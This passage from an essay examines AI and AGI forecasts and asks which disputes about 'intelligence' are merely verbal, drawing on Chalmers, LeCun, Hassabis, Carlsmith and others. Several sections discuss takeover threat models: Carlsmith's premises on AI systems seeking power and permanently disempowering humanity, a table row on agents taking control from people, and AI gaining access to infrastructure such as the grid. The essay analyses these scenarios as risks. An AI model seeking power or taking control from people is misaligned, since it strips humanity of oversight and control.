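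It also remained unclear whether Astra met the economic threshold in OpenAI's charter. EconoTimes' October 2026 article on Astra's scores notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. A GDPval result would have been more relevant to that threshold than a score on games.

ARC Prize gave the most specific reasons for declining to call Astra AGI. It said that the games are simpler than the real world, and that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness. Astra did well only with the harness that preserved its reasoning. Marcus also denied that success on the games proved Astra was AGI, and expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

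Even the size of the advance depended on the measure. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two indexes that each combine many tests. Epoch AI's index put GPT-6 Astra clearly first, with 169 points. The index from Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, gave it 61 points, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked it behind Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who extrapolated from Epoch AI's index would expect AGI sooner than someone who extrapolated from Artificial Analysis's, even if both used the same threshold for AGI.

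### What the forecasters are dating

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists things that people mean by AI "timelines", including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, the point when AI takes over AI research, the point when humans can no longer change the outcome, and finally everyone's death. A threat model may contain all of these events, but a forecast date for one doesn't apply to the others.

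The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones mainly by whether a company would choose AI over human workers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. These definitions avoid the word "intelligence" and are close to the goal definition because they concern results rather than how a system learned to achieve them.

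Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's forecasts had become only slightly earlier, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described a serious weakness in their original method. That method extended the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew how long a task an automated coder would have to handle, or whether any length would be enough.

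In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They now all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Before November, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now gives top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

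The forecasters' main evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI's help alone accounts for a 1.7-fold increase in pace. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. Their new estimates from several methods mostly fall between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems, because most of them rely on recent data from one company.

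Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding is evidence about automating AI research but not about what comes afterwards. People who expect a longer wait often accept that AI will soon do AI research, but doubt that it will then quickly master fields where data are hard to collect. METR did not study that step, so its report should not change their minds about it. This objection seems right, and it applies much more to the group's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI than to its forecast for the superhuman researcher.

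Tadepalli also questions how much AI is helping. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast as they did with GPT-5.2. This comparison understates AI's total help, since GPT-5.2 was already a capable assistant, but it is a good reason to treat informal reports of 12-fold gains with caution.

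Patel forecasts when AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in 2026 he would have said this was at least most of a decade away, but in November he expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind because of how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Patel argues that AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress, because companies mainly want methods that work and can find them by trying many ideas.

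In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still argues, as he says he has for a year and a half, that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He also still thinks it is "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work. But he now thinks AI could automate AI research without first being able to learn on the job like a new employee, and that the automated researchers could then supply whatever is missing. Progress in mathematics is strong evidence that AI can solve well-defined problems, but weaker evidence that AI research consists mostly of such problems. Expert reviewers rejected the papers in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that AI research is mostly like this.

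*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for "full automation". Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil mainly doubts that better software alone, running on a fixed supply of computers, could produce ten years of progress in about six months, and remains unpersuaded by the evidence so far that such a feedback loop would run for long.

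Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward because of Astra's results on his own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, saying progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. Taken literally, that would put a milestone ten years away only five years away. But ARC-AGI-3's games measured one part of ARC Prize's threshold, and progress on the other parts may not have doubled. The revision is notable mainly because Chollet kept his own definition of intelligence, under which earlier language models had looked weakest.

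### If everyone dated the same event

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Two people could give these dates, 13 years apart, and still agree about when each event will happen. If full automation includes work on building sites and in operating theatres, as it did in the survey question about occupations, it could come years after AI surpasses every expert at work done on a computer.

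In their debate with Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated the chance of the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. A 20% chance over the roughly two years before 2029 is about 10% a year. If that yearly chance stayed the same, the event would reach even odds in about 2033, compared with before 2029 for Kokotajlo. On this rough calculation, the gap between their dates shrinks from 13 years to a little over four. It would be wider if Erdil thinks an explosion that hasn't happened by 2029 probably never will.

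The disagreement is even smaller for the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, and Mowshowitz puts the chance below 50%, but "not so far under". Unless there is a slowdown, Mowshowitz would also be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. A reader who saw only the headlines might read one forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027 and the other as a rejection of it.

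Comparing forecasts of the same event can also reveal disagreements that similar dates hide. Suppose two people expect "AGI by 2030", but one means AI that can do AI research and the other means machines that can do every job. The second person expects far more to happen by that date.

Much of the remaining factual dispute is about how quickly an automated researcher would lead to AI that is better than experts at everything else. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research speeds up. The people Tadepalli describes expect the need for data from the outside world to slow progress. Both sides could learn a lot from the first models built largely by automated researchers. If those models learned to manage a building site or negotiate a contract from little experience, people with late dates should move them earlier.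 If the models were much better at programming and mathematics but no quicker to learn other work, Lifland and colleagues would have reason to forecast a later date for top-expert-dominating AI, even if they had been right about the superhuman researcher.

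## Which of the disagreements are only verbal?

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts moved closer together once both estimated the chance of the same event. Philosophers call a dispute verbal if a change like that would leave nothing to argue about. Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a "merely verbal" dispute is to declare it over. That would be a serious mistake if the dispute was really about how dangerous AI is, so it helps to have a test for whether a dispute is verbal.

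### How to test for a verbal dispute

The philosopher William James gave a famous example of a verbal disagreement. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel turns as he walks. The disagreement is only verbal because everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

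In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers proposes a test called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a remaining disagreement that, if settled, would help settle the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about facts; otherwise, it was probably only about the word. The test can fail for very basic words. For example, people whose only moral word was "good" could not state a moral disagreement without it. "Intelligence" is not basic in this way, since all three definitions explain it in other words.

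For disputes about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own subscript. Suppose one neighbour says that Ana is the most intelligent student on her street because she predicts walking times well, and another says that Ben is because he always gets to class on time. They could write intelligence₁ for skill at prediction and intelligence₂ for skill at achieving goals. If they then agree that Ana has more intelligence₁ and Ben has more intelligence₂, the argument is over. If Ana's supporter also claims that she would find her way out of a strange city faster than Ben, they can test that claim.

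Whether a disagreement is only verbal depends on who is arguing as well as on what they say, so the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another. Agreement can also be only verbal, since two people who both say that AI will soon be intelligent may expect very different machines.

### Five disputes without the word

The table applies the test to the main disputes about AI risk. Its sentences don't use the words "intelligence" or "AGI", except in the label of the last row.

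| Dispute | What both sides can accept | What they can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger training runs lower log loss, and some recent models learn unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people. | Current methods can produce a system that learns any job as fast as a person, even with little data and no automatic way to check its work. |
| Goals | A system could predict text very well without wanting anything. | Rewarding models for results usually gives them lasting goals that nobody intended. |
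| Power-seeking | A system could be excellent at achieving a goal that is terrible for people. | The agents that companies build will often find that taking control from people serves their goals. |
| Takeoff | AI already does a substantial part of AI research. | Once AI does all of it, each doubling of ability will take less time than the last. |
| Arrival of AGI | GPT-6 Astra matches or beats people at some tasks but not at others. | By 2040, AI will be able to do every job, including physical ones. |

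All five disputes are therefore partly factual, but they differ in how much of the argument is about words.

In the scaling dispute, critics used to predict that larger language models would not master unfamiliar games, and that prediction failed. A critic who still says that Astra isn't intelligent, because its training used so much data, may not be predicting anything. A good way to find out is to ask what Astra will be unable to do. If the critic can name nothing and objects only to the amount of training data, the rest of the dispute is verbal. If the critic says Astra will be slow to learn how to run a political campaign, researchers can test that.

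More of the dispute about goals is verbal. Sutton calls having a goal the essence of intelligence, while Bengio and colleagues want to build a highly intelligent system with no goals. Both could accept that such a system might answer questions well. Sutton could decline to call it intelligent, but that would not change how it behaves. The remaining question is whether such a system can be built, and the experiments on whether models learn to seek high scores in training are relevant to it.

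The word "intelligence" can hide agreement about power-seeking. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes LeCun as saying, "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." Omohundro and Bostrom would agree, since they expect a system to seek control as a means to some other goal, such as playing chess. LeCun disagrees with them in claiming that people would stay at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable. Müller and Cannon's charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning also leaves open the factual question of whether broadly capable systems tend to reconsider their goals.

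The dispute over takeoff is the least verbal of the five. Chalmers already replaced intelligence in his version of the argument with whatever capacity helps systems build better systems, and economists can ask, without mentioning intelligence, whether ideas are getting harder to find. The dispute over whether Astra is AGI is almost entirely verbal. OpenAI's president and ARC Prize had the same game scores and gave different verdicts. No further score would settle the dispute unless they also disagree about which jobs Astra will succeed at.

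### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search many possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

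Hassabis said he meant general "in the Turing Machine sense". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He thinks brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, whose design would let them learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also accepted that any real, finite system must specialise to some degree.

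Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) answered for LeCun's side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say the claim misses the point even if it is true, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The fraction of possible rules that a learner can represent can be tiny. Suppose a rule answers yes or no for every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 sets of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. A learner with 1,000 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so it can represent at most about one rule in 17 million. But nearly all the rules it misses are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis can accept this arithmetic and still hold that people learn a huge variety of useful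 rules, which LeCun can accept too.

"General₁" could mean able to learn anything computable with unlimited resources, and "general₂" could mean good at every kind of problem with the resources one actually has. Hassabis says people are general₁ and LeCun says they aren't general₂, so both can be right. The only factual disagreement left in this part of the exchange is whether brains are general₁, and neither of them needs the answer to build or regulate AI.

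LeCun's other statements support this reading. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta, where he then worked, preferred "advanced machine intelligence". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and many people would call such machines AGI.

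Some disagreements are real, though, such as whether specialised systems will beat broad ones. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that they will, and say that we should not use the same AI for protein folding and for laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem can't settle the matter, because the problems people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several related tasks together can help. They also count a broad model as specialised if it sends different tasks to different internal parts, which makes their claim harder to refute. A fair test would require deciding in advance which models count as specialised, then comparing them with broad models on the same task.

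The paper also repeats LeCun's argument that language models are unreliable over long outputs because their errors accumulate. If a model makes a fatal error with probability e at each word, the chance that n words contain none is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an average of one such error per 1,000 words, a 5,000-word text has less than a 1% chance of containing none. But the formula assumes the model can never correct a mistake. AI systems have since produced long, computer-checked mathematical proofs, so they evidently can correct errors or discard failed attempts, at least where they can check their work.

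Hassabis's and LeCun's timelines are harder to compare than their tone suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that a month after the exchange, both said at Davos that today's language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it. In May, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years. LeCun had called people who expected AGI in a year or two "completely delusional", which does not contradict a five-year forecast. To find out whether they disagree, one would have to ask both whether they agree that "By the middle of 2031, AI will be able to do almost any mental task that people can." This is close to Hassabis's definition of AGI, and LeCun could answer without accepting the term.

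### Two arguments that avoid the word

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed arguments for existential risk from AI almost without using the word "intelligence". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says that "very little will rest on the term" and invites readers who dislike it to substitute a list of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating. His argument is about systems with three properties:

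- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that its model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

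AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays Go, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it chose the plan to advance an objective of its own.

Carlsmith then sets out six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

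1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways and cause enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
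5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 he put the probability of the whole chain at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. His original estimate for the first premise was 65%, which implies that he gave the other five together about an 8% chance if the first held. Most of his doubt was therefore about what would happen once such systems could be built. A critic who says machines can never be truly intelligent challenges at most the first premise, and only if "truly intelligent" means something a system needs in order to hack or plan.

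The three properties also overlap with more than one definition of intelligence. Advanced capability is close to the goal definition, and strategic awareness requires some ability to predict. But Carlsmith does not assume that the system can keep learning while in use, so a system that learns new skills very inefficiently could still be dangerous.

An argument that avoids the word "intelligence" can still rely on other vague words. Carlsmith thinks confusion about concepts such as planning is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He counts a system as planning if describing it that way predicts its behaviour well enough. Critics who find this too loose can follow Chalmers's advice and drop the word "planning" too. They could instead ask about specific behaviour, such as whether an agent that loses access to one computer will look for another that serves the same purpose.

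Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also divide intelligence into separate concepts, but they reach much less alarming conclusions. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to split intelligence into capability and power. Roughly, capability is what a system can do when asked, and power is how much it can change the world around it.

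An anecdote in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* shows why it is useful to distinguish the two. When its author gave the goal definition of intelligence, the other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Using separate terms lets people call these leaders powerful without implying that they are the most intelligent.

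If we separate capability from power, we can ask how one leads to the other. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a diagram in which Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two answers. They reject the view that more capable AI inevitably becomes more powerful, and think that whether it does depends on institutions, incentives and regulation.

This improves on arguments that treat power as part of intelligence, but it does not refute Carlsmith, who also treats capability and power as separate and says that his argument does not require superintelligence. Skill at hacking or strategy first gives power to whoever controls the system. Carlsmith needs his fourth and fifth premises to explain how a system would come to take power for itself.

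Both sides can accept that an AI able to plan a blackout has no power over the electricity grid until it has some way to access the grid. They disagree about whether people can stop very capable systems from gaining power that nobody meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, while Carlsmith gives substantial weight to the possibility that they can't. This dispute is about facts, and it is easier to see once both sides stop arguing about superintelligence.

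### When the word itself matters

Suppose a school offers free gym membership to athletes, and its chess champion applies. Everyone knows what chess players do, so the dispute over whether the champion is an athlete is only verbal by Chalmers's test. But the answer decides whether the champion gets the membership. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this kind of argument metalinguistic negotiation. The parties are arguing about how people should use a word, even though they seem to be describing something, and each side may have good reasons.

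Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis looks like a negotiation of this kind. Goldfeder and colleagues respond to the objection that their complaint about "general" is mere semantics by saying that semantics are extremely important when defining the goal of an entire field. If researchers believe that humans are general, they may settle for imitating humans. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They measure it by speed of learning, so it is close to the skill-acquisition definition. They don't specify who decides which tasks are useful. Whether this target would lead to better research is partly a factual question, even though the choice of name is not.

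More evidence may never end such a negotiation. The philosopher W. B. Gallie held that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". People who understand these concepts well keep disagreeing about how to apply them, because they use the words to praise as well as to describe. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed, but does not decide whether it has all of them. It may not meet Gallie's condition that the rival parties share a model example. Many AI researchers treat the human mind as the model of general intelligence, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that it is one. Even a partial fit is a reason to expect that better AI will not settle what "intelligence" means.

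Verbal disputes can have practical consequences when a contract or law uses a word before people agree on its meaning. Chalmers mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. The dispute is about the word "argument", but its outcome determines whether the customer got what he paid for. Similarly, if an investor had rights to a company's models until the company achieved AGI, a verbal dispute about AGI could be worth billions of dollars. The parties could not resolve it by dropping the word, because the word is in the contract.

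Aguilera Briones designed a framework called DAF-AGI for judging whether a definition is suitable for such uses. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on whether:

- independent testers could apply it;
- it requires a broad range of abilities;
- it takes a clear position on autonomy;
- it specifies what the system has to match, such as an average adult or an expert;
- its threshold stays stable over time.

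A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule.

The definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work, got a partial rating on all five questions. The typical performance-based definition, the only kind that supported the claim that AGI has arrived, got a low rating for breadth, autonomy and the standard of comparison. Under such a definition, someone who wants a positive verdict can choose the tasks and the people to compare the system with. One author assigned the ratings and says that other people need to apply the framework before it can be considered validated.

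The ratings also assume that a definition is meant for reaching a public verdict. A rule meant to trigger safety measures early should tolerate some false alarms, but a contract that transfers billions of dollars should not. A government and an investor could therefore reasonably use different thresholds for AGI, as long as neither treats the other's verdict as its own. Research on how AI systems behave and what harm they could do doesn't need a verdict, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges.

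A vague word can stay useful as long as nobody needs to know its precise boundary. A road sign 300 kilometres away can just say "Paris", but a driver who has to stop exactly where Paris begins needs a map with a line on it. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, it fell short of human-level ability on any ordinary definition, so people could discuss AGI without choosing one. GPT-6 Astra passes some proposed tests of AGI and fails others. A contract from the earlier period that used "AGI" without defining it might have seemed clear to everyone who signed it, but become unclear when they needed to apply it.
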